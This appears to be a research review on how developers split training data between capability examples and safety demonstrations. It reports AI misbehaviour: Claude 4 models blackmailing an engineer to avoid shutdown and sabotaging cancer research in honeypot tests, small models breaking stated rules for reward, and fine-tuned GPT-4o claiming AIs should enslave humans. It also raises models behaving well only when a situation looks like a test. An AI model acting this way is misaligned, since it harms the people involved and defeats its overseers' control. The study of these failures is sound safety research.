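# Dividing AI Training Data Between Capability Examples and Safety Demonstrations

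## What is being divided: training stages, kinds of example and units

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it in several stages and choose a mixture of data for each. Most of the data is meant to make the model better at tasks such as mathematics, programming or operating software. A smaller part is meant to make it behave safely, for instance by declining to help with a crime. Both parts draw on the same training budget, so developers have to decide how large the safety part should be, what to include in it and at which stage to use it. The decision is hard mainly because developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet once deployed, and have to guess how it will behave in the situations they leave out.

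A *capability example* is a training item meant to make the model better at a task, such as a solved maths problem. A *safety demonstration* shows safe conduct, such as a refusal, a careful answer, or an agent (a model that acts through software tools) declining to take a harmful shortcut. *Safety data* includes these demonstrations as well as explanations, documents and training tasks that reward safe behaviour. The *safety share* is the fraction of a training mixture that is safety data. It can differ tenfold depending on whether one counts examples or tokens.

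### The stages of training

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Training reduces the *loss*, which for a single token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *Nemotron 3 Super* (NVIDIA, 2026) reports a pretraining run of 25 trillion tokens. The run's capability examples include about 15 million short Python exercises, each a description of a function followed by code that implements it.

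Safety items at this stage look like ordinary text too. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short first-person comments into web documents, each assessing the preceding passage against a written list of principles. For example, a forum post on how to cheat pensioners might have a comment halfway down explaining why the commenter would not help. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) rewrote harmful passages to keep the facts but frame them as dangerous, and turned the worst passages into requests paired with refusals. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) recast similar material as moral lessons for educational websites.

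Mid-training has no settled definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the word for any phase between pretraining and the final fine-tuning, with specialised documents mixed into general ones. The phase is typically smaller than pretraining and larger than fine-tuning. NVIDIA mid-trained the model in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) on 65.4 billion tokens aimed at software engineering. A typical capability example in that data is a bug report from the code-hosting site GitHub, with the surrounding code and the fix that programmers accepted.

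A safety item for the same stage could be a news article or a science fiction story about an AI system that acts well. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) generated millions of such documents and used them in pretraining and mid-training. In one scenario, an AI designs its own successor. In the aligned version, it makes the successor faithful to the developers' specification, even though its own preferences may not survive. Training on model-written documents like these to change what a model knows and expects is called synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) apply SDF to a base model at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The base model has finished pretraining but has not yet learned to chat.

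Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given responses to given prompts. A capability example might be a competition maths problem with a long worked solution. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA discarded reasoning responses of fewer than 5,000 tokens. For safety demonstrations, NVIDIA's pipeline for Nemotron 3 Super first assigns each risky prompt a suitable kind of response. This may be a brief refusal, an answer to the innocent part of the request, or supportive resources, such as a helpline number for someone who writes about harming themselves.

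In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts rather than copying a supplied response, something scores them, and training reinforces those that score well. For programming-contest problems, a capability example, NVIDIA's system compiles the model's C++ program, runs it against tests, and awards 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, includes a safety example from OpenAI in which a user drafting a wellness post cannot find a clinical trial on Crohn's disease that the model cited earlier. The scoring guide rewards a plain retraction and marks down invented citations.

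### The mixture objective

At any of these stages one can write the goal of training as a weighted sum:

L = (1 − a)·L_capability + a·L_safety

Here L_capability is the average loss on the capability examples, L_safety is the average loss on the safety data, and a is a number between 0 and 1. Training changes the model's parameters in a direction that lowers L. That direction is also a weighted sum, in which the safety data has weight a and the capability examples have weight 1 − a. At a = 0 the safety data has no effect. The same expression works for RL if L stands for the negative of the expected score.

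In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this objective to fine-tune general models for medicine, writing ρ instead of a. They average each term over its own dataset, so they can change the safety weight without adding or removing examples.

A developer can also leave a unset, shuffle both kinds of data together and average the loss over all of it. This still sets a implicitly, to a value that depends on how the loss is averaged. Averaging over tokens gives a = T_s / (T_s + T_c), where T_s and T_c are the numbers of safety and capability tokens. Averaging within each example and then across examples gives a = n_s / (n_s + n_c), where n_s and n_c are the numbers of safety and capability examples.

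Suppose a mixture of one million examples contains 50,000 safety items of 300 tokens each, and the other 950,000 examples average 3,000 tokens. The safety items total 15 million tokens and the rest total 2.85 billion, so safety makes up 5% of the examples but about 0.5% of the tokens. To raise safety to 5% of the tokens at these lengths, while keeping the mixture at one million examples, the developer would need roughly 345,000 safety items, more than a third of the mixture.

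In real data, the share of documents and the share of tokens can differ widely. Minder and colleagues annotated about 10% of their pretraining documents, but the comments average 53 tokens and together added only 0.55% to the token count.

A single line of code can determine whether training averages the loss over tokens or over conversations. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that averaging over tokens lets a long response contribute more to the update than a short one, and that the choice of average alone can push one run towards rambling answers and another run on the same data towards concise ones. NVIDIA had a similar problem with Nemotron 3 Super, which became markedly worse at tasks with a long input and a short output after a single stage of SFT. The team therefore averaged over tokens in a first stage and over conversations in a second, to stop long outputs from dominating. NVIDIA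 does not discuss how this affected safety, but because refusals are short, the switch should also have raised their weight without changing their number.

Compute is a third unit, and it matters most in RL, where the model has to generate its attempts before anything can score them. NVIDIA allows a coding agent up to two hours for one attempt, and the same compute could generate a great many chat replies. Jagadeesh and colleagues measure their safety share in compute. Two of their models train on identical data for 95% of the compute. For the remaining 5%, one gets safety data and the other gets more of the standard mixture. The second model is a *compute-matched baseline*, which rules out the explanation that the first did better merely because it trained for longer.

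### Why equal shares can have unequal influence

Repetition, like length, is a reason why the nominal share and the actual influence differ. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) sampled the same items again when it needed more data in a domain than was available. The 50,000 safety items above could be 50,000 different situations or 5,000 situations shown ten times each. The share is the same, but repetition may make the *task coverage*, meaning the range of tasks, settings and interfaces in which the model meets the behaviour during training, far narrower.

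The size of the loss also matters, because text that a model already predicts well barely changes the model. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the amount of each kind of data from how strongly the model's errors on it drive learning. They trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, with seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. Then they repeated the run with the same data but doubled the relative weight on the mathematics loss. The score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 27.67 to 38.59, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose slightly from 31.40 to 32.27.

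Something similar probably holds for safety data. A stock refusal is easy to predict after its first few words, so most of its tokens should carry little loss, whereas a reasoned answer to an unfamiliar dilemma carries more. The effect is stricter in RL. In NVIDIA's method, an attempt counts only if it scores better or worse than the other attempts at the same prompt. If the model already responds safely in all sixteen tries, the prompt uses compute and teaches the model nothing. This may be one reason NVIDIA's team ran an automated attack against an early version of the model and kept the prompts that most often succeeded.

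Order can matter more than any of these. Li and colleagues also trained the model on the same 26.25 billion tokens of knowledge and 3.75 billion of mathematics one after the other, in both orders. The model scored 36.62 on GSM8K when mathematics came last, but only 0.76 when it came first, having lost nearly all the mathematics it had learned. A dataset's influence therefore can't be inferred from its token share alone. The results don't measure the effect of a given safety share, because they come from single runs of a small model trained without safety data.

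### Three ways for a situation to be new

A situation is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when it differs from the training data in a way that matters. The label is not very useful unless it comes with a description of the difference. Three kinds come up repeatedly in work on safety data.

The simplest case is testing a model on a new topic. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained one model on safety data only from health conversations and tested it on subjects outside medicine, including cheating on programming tasks.

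The interface can also change while the topic stays the same. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of its RL tasks for harmlessness were chats without tools. Users then began to give models tools, such as an email account. Kutasov and colleagues later took existing chat tasks and added descriptions of tools that didn't help with the user's request. They left the request itself unchanged, so the interface changed slightly but the topic didn't.

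The third difference is the model's role. In the "difficult advice" data that Kutasov and colleagues built, the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, whereas in their tests the model faces the dilemma itself and has to act. Telling a manager not to falsify a record is easier than leaving the record alone when one has the password and something to gain. Such tests, called *honeypot evaluations*, offer the model a tempting harmful action, such as blackmailing the engineer who is about to shut it down, to see whether the model takes it.

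One test can combine several shifts. Compared with the advice data, the blackmail scenario changes both the interface and the role, so a good score shows that safe conduct carried over despite both changes, but not which change was the harder one. Other held-out tests are fairly close to the training data. Tice and colleagues set aside 1,503 questions for which they generated no documents, but these have the same form as the questions they did use, with a scenario and two possible actions, one of them aligned.

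### Where the positions part

Researchers draw three different conclusions from such experiments. The first is that safety training needs to cover a wider range of tasks than capability training does, because capability training keeps extending models to new settings, and a model without safety training for a setting falls back on habits from pretraining. The second is that a small share of safety data is enough, because safe behaviour in different areas depends on common traits, and reinforcing those traits in a few realistic areas improves behaviour in the rest. The third is that the content of the data matters more than its amount or range, and that explanations and documents about why an action is right teach more than demonstrations of the action. These views can be combined, and Kutasov and colleagues argue for both diversity and explanation.

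The disagreement is over four questions. The first is whether safety keeps improving as the safety share grows, and when the model starts to lose skill or to over-refuse, which means turning down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. The second is whether more varied safety data helps reliably or only in some mixtures. The third is whether safe behaviour lasts through later capability training by itself or needs *replay*, the mixing of earlier safety data into later stages, which *GR-SAP* (2026) does at a fixed ratio. The fourth is whether better test results carry over to real use. There is an obvious reason to doubt that they do, since a developer can improve a honeypot score by training on scenarios that resemble the honeypot.

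## The case that safety needs wider task coverage than skill

The argument for wide coverage has two premises. The first is that skill transfers, so a model trained on many tasks can usually do tasks it wasn't trained on. The second is that the safe way to do a task depends on details that a model doesn't learn by learning to do the task. If both are true, developers have to demonstrate safe conduct on more tasks than they need to teach the skill. The argument doesn't determine what share of the training data should be safety demonstrations.

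The first premise has recent support, but the second is contentious. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) reports that further training on office tasks also made a model better at programming, apparently because both kinds of work need habits such as checking a result against the original goal.

### Competent agents with the wrong goal

The worry that skill and good conduct generalise differently is older than today's language-model agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. In training, it was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to go right, so when the researchers moved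 the coin to random places, it still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

In this kind of failure, called *goal misgeneralisation*, the agent keeps its skill in a new situation but earns little reward, because it acts as though it were pursuing a different reward from the intended one. On the training levels, "reach the coin" and "go right" lead to the same behaviour, so nothing in training favours the first over the second. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or dies. A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels and found that it still picked up the coin in 59% of the altered levels. A crude program that only moves and jumps to the right did almost as well, so the agent probably picked up most of those coins just because they were in its way.

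The game generates a new layout for every level, and this variety taught the agent to handle layouts it had never seen. It did little to teach the agent to pursue the coin, because the coin was always by the right-hand wall. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random position in just 2% of the training levels, the agents pursued it far more reliably, and more randomisation helped further.

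That result supports the case for coverage, since it shows that training can be varied enough to teach an agent a skill but not varied enough to teach it the right goal. It also suggests that a small amount of added variety may be enough to fix this. However, it is hard to know what to vary. The CoinRun researchers knew because they had built the ambiguity themselves. The 2% figure also doesn't hold in general. In a maze game, the researchers trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner and then gradually enlarged the region in which the cheese could appear. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

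Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the definition beyond RL and required that the model be able to do the intended task in the new setting, since otherwise the failure is one of skill. In one example, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and can pick up shields for protection. They trained it in 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, the agent kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included some time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200.

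In another case, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten worked examples of evaluating an expression with two unknowns, in which the model first asks the user for the missing values. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" Every example had included a question before the answer, and the model copied the questioning along with the arithmetic.

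Missing a coin is harmless, unlike blackmail, but the structure of the problem carries over. During training, doing a task well and doing it safely often call for the same action, so a model that has learned only to do the task well will look as though it has also learned to do it safely. For language models, *Jailbroken*, by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, uses the term *mismatched generalisation* for safety training that fails to extend to a domain where the model has capabilities.

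### Why safe conduct might depend on more of the task

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* gives a simple version of the second premise by treating an unsafe request as a combination of a task and an object. Designing a cycle is harmless, for example, but designing a bomb is harmful. Ten tasks and ten objects give a hundred combinations, and neither the task nor the object alone determines which are unsafe.

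In that study's experiments on synthetic data, safety fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly, and the change sorted inputs into a safe cluster and an unsafe one. If the internal representation of an unsafe request fell closer to the safe cluster, the model processed the request as though it were safe. This is a plausible explanation for gaps in coverage, since a model that generally distinguishes safe requests from unsafe ones can still place a new combination closer to the wrong cluster.

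For agents, the right precaution can depend on even smaller details of the task. In software for managing a company's clients and sales, the skill hardly changes from task to task, because the agent fills in a form and clicks "save". But adding a client's phone number may call for a warning that the record contains personal data, while marking a deal as won may call for checking that its stated probability is 100%. An agent that had only seen examples of the first precaution would be unlikely to take the second.

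### Learning from a safe teacher and an unsafe one

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) make the second premise measurable in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* They train a student to imitate a teacher on some tasks, then check whether it also acts like the teacher on tasks left out of training. They do this once with a safe teacher and once with an unsafe one, where "unsafe" means only that the teacher does the tasks without regard to safety.

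This design distinguishes difficulty in learning safe behaviour from difficulty in carrying it over to new tasks. In the first case, the student of the safe teacher should do worse even on the training tasks. In the second, the two students should do about equally well on the training tasks, but the student of the safe teacher should do worse on new ones.

Safety takes two forms in their work. *Risk avoidance* means staying out of banned states, as a drone stays out of restricted airspace. *Risk handling* means coping with disturbances, such as a gust of wind. Formally, the agent's total reward must not fall much when disturbances change how the environment responds.

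Slutzky and colleagues measure success by *imitation error*, the difference between the student's action and the teacher's action on the same input. They avoid comparing rewards because safety requirements change how much reward an agent can earn.

Their theory concerns about the simplest agent one could give a safety requirement. The state of the system is a list of m numbers, x, and the action is another list, u. At each step

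x_{t+1} = A·x_t + B·u_t + D·w_t

where A determines how the state develops by itself, B gives the effect of the action, and w is a disturbance. The reward at each step is

r_t = −x_tᵀ·Q·x_t − u_tᵀ·R·u_t

The first term penalises deviation of the state from zero, and the second penalises effort. The matrix Q sets how much each kind of deviation matters, and only Q changes from task to task.

For every Q, the best action is a matrix times the current state, u = K(Q)·x. If the disturbances are random and average out to zero, control theory has a standard formula for the best matrix, K_unsafe(Q). A different construction gives K_safe(Q), the best matrix against the worst disturbance of limited total size. Engineers call this requirement *H∞-robustness*. Learning to do new tasks then means learning one of these two functions from Q to K, and the question is which is harder to learn.

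### Steepness and the number of examples

The theorem compares how steep the two functions are. The Lipschitz constant of K is the largest possible ratio of a change in output to the change in input that produced it:

Lip(K) = sup ‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

where the supremum runs over all pairs of different tasks. If the constant is large, two nearly identical tasks can require very different behaviour.

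A one-dimensional example shows how this affects coverage. Suppose someone wants to estimate a function to within 0.05 everywhere on the interval from 0 to 1, using the value at the nearest sample. If the slope never exceeds 1, every point must be within 0.05 of a sample, so ten evenly spaced samples are enough, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If the slope can reach 5, every point must be within 0.01 of a sample, which takes 50 samples, five times as many. With two inputs and a square grid, the numbers rise to 100 and 2,500, a 25-fold difference (if the slope bound applies to the larger of the two input changes).

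Slutzky and colleagues prove that, under three conditions,

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / (‖A‖·(2 + 4·‖B‖²·‖R⁻¹‖)) · Lip(K_unsafe)

Here ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch a vector, and the norms of the other matrices are defined the same way. The number α, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how closely A, B and R align in the directions where their effects are strongest. The first condition sets an upper limit on ‖A‖, so the system must settle quickly if left alone. The second is that A, B and D are symmetric and commute with each other and with R, which splits the problem into separate one-dimensional problems. The third is a mild requirement that the state and the disturbance both play a role in the dimension that determines α.

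The multiplier can be arbitrarily large, but it can also be smaller than 1, and then the theorem guarantees no gap. In one set of the paper's experiments, ‖B‖ is 0.5, ‖R⁻¹‖ is 1 and α is 0.9, so the multiplier is 0.243/‖A‖. It is about 4.9 when ‖A‖ is 0.05. It drops below 1 once ‖A‖ exceeds 0.243, but the first condition still allows ‖A‖ up to about 0.36.

So the guarantee is strongest when ‖A‖ is tiny, which means for systems that barely need controlling. Another result in the paper, an upper bound on Lip(K_unsafe) that is proportional to ‖A‖, explains why. When a system settles by itself, the ordinary controller needs to do little whatever the task, so its function from Q to K is almost flat. Much of the large ratio comes from that flatness, so the ratio does not show that safe control becomes extremely complicated.

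Slutzky and colleagues also estimated both constants numerically for many randomly generated systems, including 90 runs without the theorem's three conditions imposed, and found that the safe function was consistently steeper.

### Four comparisons between the teachers

They then trained students in three settings. The first, a linear system, had two versions. In one, the student received the correct matrix K for each of 64,000 training tasks and was tested on 16,000 others. In the other, the student saw only states and actions from 800 training tasks.

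The second setting is a simulated quadcopter, a four-rotor drone, that has to fly to a target. The student learned from flights to 30 targets and was tested on ten new ones. The risk-avoidance teacher steered around 25 forbidden cubes. The risk-handling teacher had trained against an adversary that could push the drone with a force of up to a fifth of its weight.

In the third setting, a language model uses customer-management software in a web browser. The teachers were two copies of GPT-5.2, one with seven safety rules in its instructions and one without. The student, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, trained on 24 kinds of task and was tested on six new ones. It never saw the rules, so it had to learn them from the actions of the teacher that had them.

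| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, K given | Unsafe | 13.21 | 14.16 |
| Linear system, K given | Safe | 1.21 | 1,265.53 |
| Linear system, actions only | Unsafe | 1.36 | 33.76 |
| Linear system, actions only | Safe | 2.16 | 4,018.10 |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Quadcopter | Safe (risk avoidance) | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter | Safe (risk handling) | 0.71 | 194.16 |
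| Customer management | Unsafe | 15.77% | 16.93% |
| Customer management | Safe | 16.48% | 25.94% |

For the linear system and the quadcopter, the figures are squared errors relative to the size of the correct output, multiplied by 10,000. An error of 14.16 therefore means the student was typically off by about 4%, and 1,265.53 means about 36%. For customer management, the figure is the percentage of actions that differed from the teacher's by even one character.

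The linear system with K given shows the pattern most clearly. The student of the unsafe teacher did almost as well on new tasks as on its training tasks. The student of the safe teacher fitted its training tasks even more closely, but did about 90 times worse than the other student on new ones. The pattern is slightly less clear in larger systems. With 20 dimensions instead of 10, the safe function was also harder to fit in training, with an error of 188 against 46 for the unsafe function, but the gap on new tasks was still far larger (1,463 against 47).

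In the quadcopter setting, the two safe students' errors on new targets were about six and eight times the unsafe student's. Skill also transferred imperfectly, since the unsafe student's error was 75 times higher on new targets than on old ones. Thirty targets is very little training, and the first premise holds only in a relative sense.

### Whether imitation error measures harm

A student that copied the unsafe quadcopter teacher perfectly would have an imitation error of zero and would still fly through the forbidden cubes. The safe teacher's student makes larger imitation errors, but it is copying a better teacher and may well crash less often. The table therefore shows that the safe student falls further short of its own teacher on new tasks, as Slutzky and colleagues claim, but not which student is safer.

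The number is hard to interpret even as a measure of that shortfall. A 12% error in a rotor command, typical of the risk-avoidance student on new targets, may be harmless in open air but disastrous beside a cube. The researchers also measured errors along the teacher's flights. A student flying by itself would drift from those paths into states for which it has no example, so the number could understate the true consequences.

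Exact matching raises a more specific doubt in the customer-management setting, where much of what the safe teacher adds is free-text warnings to the user. A student that gives an adequate warning in different words counts as wrong, just like one that gives no warning.

The safe teacher's demonstrations contain 2,673 actions and the unsafe teacher's 2,349, so safety accounts for roughly 12% of the safe teacher's actions. If the student filled in forms on new tasks as well as its unsafe counterpart, with an error of 16.93%, but matched none of the extra safety actions, its overall error would be about 27%. That is close to the 25.94% that Slutzky and colleagues found, so the whole gap could come from the safety steps, which would fit the argument. But a student that rephrased the warnings could get the same matching score as one that left them out. The software has automatic checks for whether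 an agent broke a rule, so counting violations on the six new tasks would be a better way to tell the two apart.

### Whether the result applies to frontier models

A theorem about a linear system with a ten-dimensional state proves nothing about a large language model, because the two have little in common. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge the restriction to linear control as a limitation, along with their use of the Lipschitz constant as a stand-in for generalisation. The customer-management experiment is meant to connect the theory to language models, but its student model has only 1 billion parameters, and the researchers trained only a small set of additional weights.

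The more basic reason for caution is that steepness depends on how the task is described. Two customer-management tasks can have nearly identical wording but need different precautions, so safe behaviour is a steep function of the wording. But if the model represents each task by features such as "this record contains personal data" or "this date is impossible", a simple rule gives the same precautions. A frontier model was trained on a lot of text about privacy and invalid dates, so it probably has such features already. The 1-billion-parameter student may have had weaker ones, and the quadcopter's network had none.

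The students also lacked information that a deployed model might have. The quadcopter student received its own state and the target's position but not the positions of the cubes, so it could not detect when a new route passed near a cube that none of its training flights had approached. The language-model student had to infer rules that its teacher, GPT-5.2, had been given in writing. Developers who can write down what they want may not need to demonstrate it task by task, but this does not help in situations for which no one has thought to write a rule.

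Slutzky and colleagues suspect that further training on a subset of tasks won't be enough. They don't conclude that developers should collect more tasks, and instead suggest looking for representations that make the link between a task and its safe execution simpler. Their mathematics supports that suggestion. If safe conduct really is a steep function of many features, the number of examples needed for full coverage grows so fast that no budget could pay for them. The same premise that motivates collecting more tasks therefore undermines it as a solution.

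Another stated limitation is that the students only imitate. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, reports a more encouraging result for RL with a 4-billion-parameter model. Each task states a rule, such as a limit on using an outside computing service, and breaking it earns more task reward than any way of following it. One version of the model was trained on the task reward alone. The other also lost one point of reward whenever it broke a rule, and it saw no demonstrations of how to comply.

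Both versions trained only on tasks about allocating resources. Shen then tested them on 32 tasks of a different kind, in which the model has to release a piece of work while the requirements for evidence and approval change. Both versions did all the actual work, but the one trained with the penalty finished without a violation in 89.1% of attempts, against 53.1% for the other. It had learned something about heeding requirements that applied beyond resource tasks.

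The comparison somewhat overstates the penalty's benefit, because training on task reward alone can make a model worse than it was before training. On one of the resource tasks, the untrained model completed 72.9% of attempts safely, compared with 25.0% for the model trained on reward alone and 91.7% for the model trained with the penalty. Other transfers were also weaker. When the model was trained on repairing and certifying software and tested on allocating resources, the penalty reduced profitable violations only from 45.2% to 27.4%.

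Shen's model had to learn to follow rules that its instructions always stated, while the students in the Slutzky experiments had to work out rules that no one had told them. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that coverage is most needed where the requirements are unstated.

### What went wrong with Claude 4

The most direct evidence from a frontier laboratory is Anthropic's explanation of a failure in its own models. In honeypot evaluations, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues considered three hypotheses. The training meant to make the model helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour. The behaviour might have been a side effect of other training, such as the capability tasks. Or the safety training might not have covered these scenarios, so the model relied on what it had learned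 in pretraining.

They now think the third is largely responsible. Almost all of the safety training consisted of chats without tools. That was enough while people mostly used the models for chatting, but none of it resembled the blackmail scenario. Kutasov and colleagues believe the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI tend to go.

One test supports this directly. Researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4 through a scenario in which it could sabotage cancer research, then replaced the AI's name, Claude, with other names picked at random. The model misbehaved considerably more often under the other names. This is what we would expect if safety training had attached good conduct to the Claude character but left the model's general expectations about AI systems unchanged. If the training had taught the model to misbehave, it would probably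 have behaved worst as Claude, the character it was trained to play. The name gave only partial protection, since the model still misbehaved quite often as Claude.

The rest of the evidence is less conclusive. Better safety data reduced the misbehaviour, and so did documents that changed the model's predictions of how AI systems act. Both findings fit the third hypothesis, but both interventions could have worked even if the misbehaviour had a different cause.

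Kutasov and colleagues also argue that the first two hypotheses are unlikely because alignment kept improving during RL. But that run used a smaller model and trained it only on harmlessness tasks. The result is evidence against the first hypothesis but is weak evidence about the second, since a run without capability tasks can't show whether they damage alignment. Shen found that they can, at least in a small model with tasks designed to tempt it into breaking rules. After training on task reward alone, profitable rule-breaking on one resource task rose from 12.5% to 70.8%. If something similar happened in Claude 4, wider safety coverage might still have helped, but the rewards for capability tasks would be part of the cause.

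One finding from Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the coverage argument. The "difficult advice" chats contained no tools or autonomous action, yet they greatly reduced misbehaviour in the agent scenarios. A gap in coverage may therefore have caused the misbehaviour even if demonstrations of agent tasks aren't needed to fix it.

### Broadening the training set on purpose

The practical proposal is to widen safety training before a failure shows where it was too narrow. One way is to include more kinds of decision, such as whether to accept being shut down, how to use authority over an organisation, or what to conclude when reasoning about one's own goals. Training on everyday chats and small errands covers none of these, so it is risky to rely on good behaviour in chats extending to them.

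The other way to widen coverage is to vary the circumstances of a single decision, such as the industry, the length of the conversation, the tools, and the amount of reasoning before the answer. These features shouldn't affect which decision is right, and varying them makes it harder for the model to associate the lesson with an accidental feature, as the CoinRun agent associated its reward with the right-hand side of the level.

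How new a situation is also depends on whether it falls between the training examples or outside them. A model that has learned to respect spending limits of $100 and $10,000 will probably respect a limit of $1,000. More examples with different amounts would not prepare it for a user who withdraws the limit halfway through a task and then restores it for only some purchases. Wider coverage helps most when it adds cases like this one.

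Wider coverage need not require much more data. Most safety data could stay close to ordinary use, with a small number of unusual cases spread widely around it. The CoinRun result gives some hope that a few such cases can help a lot, but only if they vary the right feature.

One objection is that unusual high-stakes scenarios tend to look artificial. A model may learn to behave well when a situation resembles a test, which would improve its scores without changing its conduct elsewhere. Another objection is that these scenarios may conflict with the rest of training. If most of a model's training rewards getting results by whatever means work, and a few scenarios at the end teach it to describe itself as restrained, a model that reasons well about its own behaviour might notice that the description doesn't fit. Broader safety data is more likely to have a lasting effect if the capability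 tasks reward the same conduct.

It is also unclear which features to vary, because no one has a list of the features that matter to a language model. Even ten features with three settings each give 59,049 combinations. If the features act more or less independently, a random sample of a few hundred combinations could be enough. But if safe conduct depends on particular combinations, as when a model should help design a cycle but not a bomb, a sample that small will miss most of the cases that matter, unless the model already has a concept that groups them.

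## The case that a small share of safety data is enough

A few hundred examples can cover a huge number of situations if the model already has a concept that groups those situations together. The case for a small safety share rests on the claim that language models have such concepts, and that the important ones describe character. Pretraining text includes the words of careful doctors, swindlers, patient teachers and fictional villains, and a model has to learn how each kind of person tends to behave to predict this text well. Later training makes the model more likely to act like some of these characters than others. A character's traits usually appear together in the text, so examples that favour a character in one setting should also change how the model behaves in many others.

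Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Chris Olah of Anthropic named this idea the *persona selection model* in 2026. A persona here is a simulated character with fairly consistent traits.

A simplified calculation shows how little data this might take. Suppose the model is uncertain between a careful character and a reckless one, and treat each training example as evidence about which of them is writing. By Bayes' rule,

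new odds = old odds × P(example | careful) / P(example | reckless)

If the careful character is just 10% more likely than the other one to write each example, 120 examples multiply the odds in its favour by 1.1¹²⁰, or about 93,000. Training doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, and real examples aren't independent, but the calculation explains why people who hold this view care more about which examples a developer picks than about how many. If both characters would refuse to explain how to build a bomb, that refusal has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and teaches the model little about character. Admitting to a mistake the user would rather not hear about probably has a higher ratio.

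The calculation leaves out a third character, who is careful about medicine but reckless about code. Medical examples fit this character as well as they fit the one who is careful about both. How far a lesson generalizes therefore depends on how natural such split characters are to the model, which has to be determined by experiment.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence comes from training models to behave badly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for simple Python code and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security hole. They then asked the model neutral questions unrelated to programming. Asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, it sometimes answered that AIs are superior and should enslave humans. It also praised Nazis and gave dangerous advice. This spread of bad conduct from a narrow task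 to unrelated ones is called *emergent misalignment*.

The rate depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original figures as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance.

Two comparisons show what the model had picked up. Training on secure code produced no misalignment. On the same questions, training on the insecure code also produced none when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security course. A decent teacher would supply flawed code for a course, so those examples don't favour a malicious character. The misaligned model still refused most harmful requests, as Evans explains in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about the work, so it wasn't simply "jailbroken", meaning stripped of its refusals.

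Evans offers a tentative explanation. A malicious assistant is more likely to write insecure code than a well-meaning one, so each training step on such code makes the assistant slightly more malicious. The model could fit the training data by becoming malicious only when writing code, but nothing in the data rewards it for staying decent elsewhere, so the change spreads.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They identified the features that had become more active after training on bad advice, then strengthened or weakened each one. The most influential feature normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it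 suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by scoring its answers. A score contains far less information than a written answer, so they suggest that the training drew on something the model already represented.

The effect was also easy to reverse. Training the insecure-code model for 35 more steps, with four examples of secure code per step, reduced misalignment to 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, but the resulting model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. This suggests that a small share of safety data can correct a model's general disposition, but may be less effective against specific bad habits that the data doesn't cover.

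Later work supports the idea that the characters come first. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. A search of a million web documents for text that activates these features turned up recurring stories about villains and domination.

Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf ran identical answers through a 14-billion-parameter model under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious, and extracted a set of directions from the differences in the model's internal activity. Removing those directions throughout a harmful fine-tune cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%. It also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the intervention affected more than the persona. Because the model had already been through instruction training, the experiment can't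 show that the directions came from pretraining.

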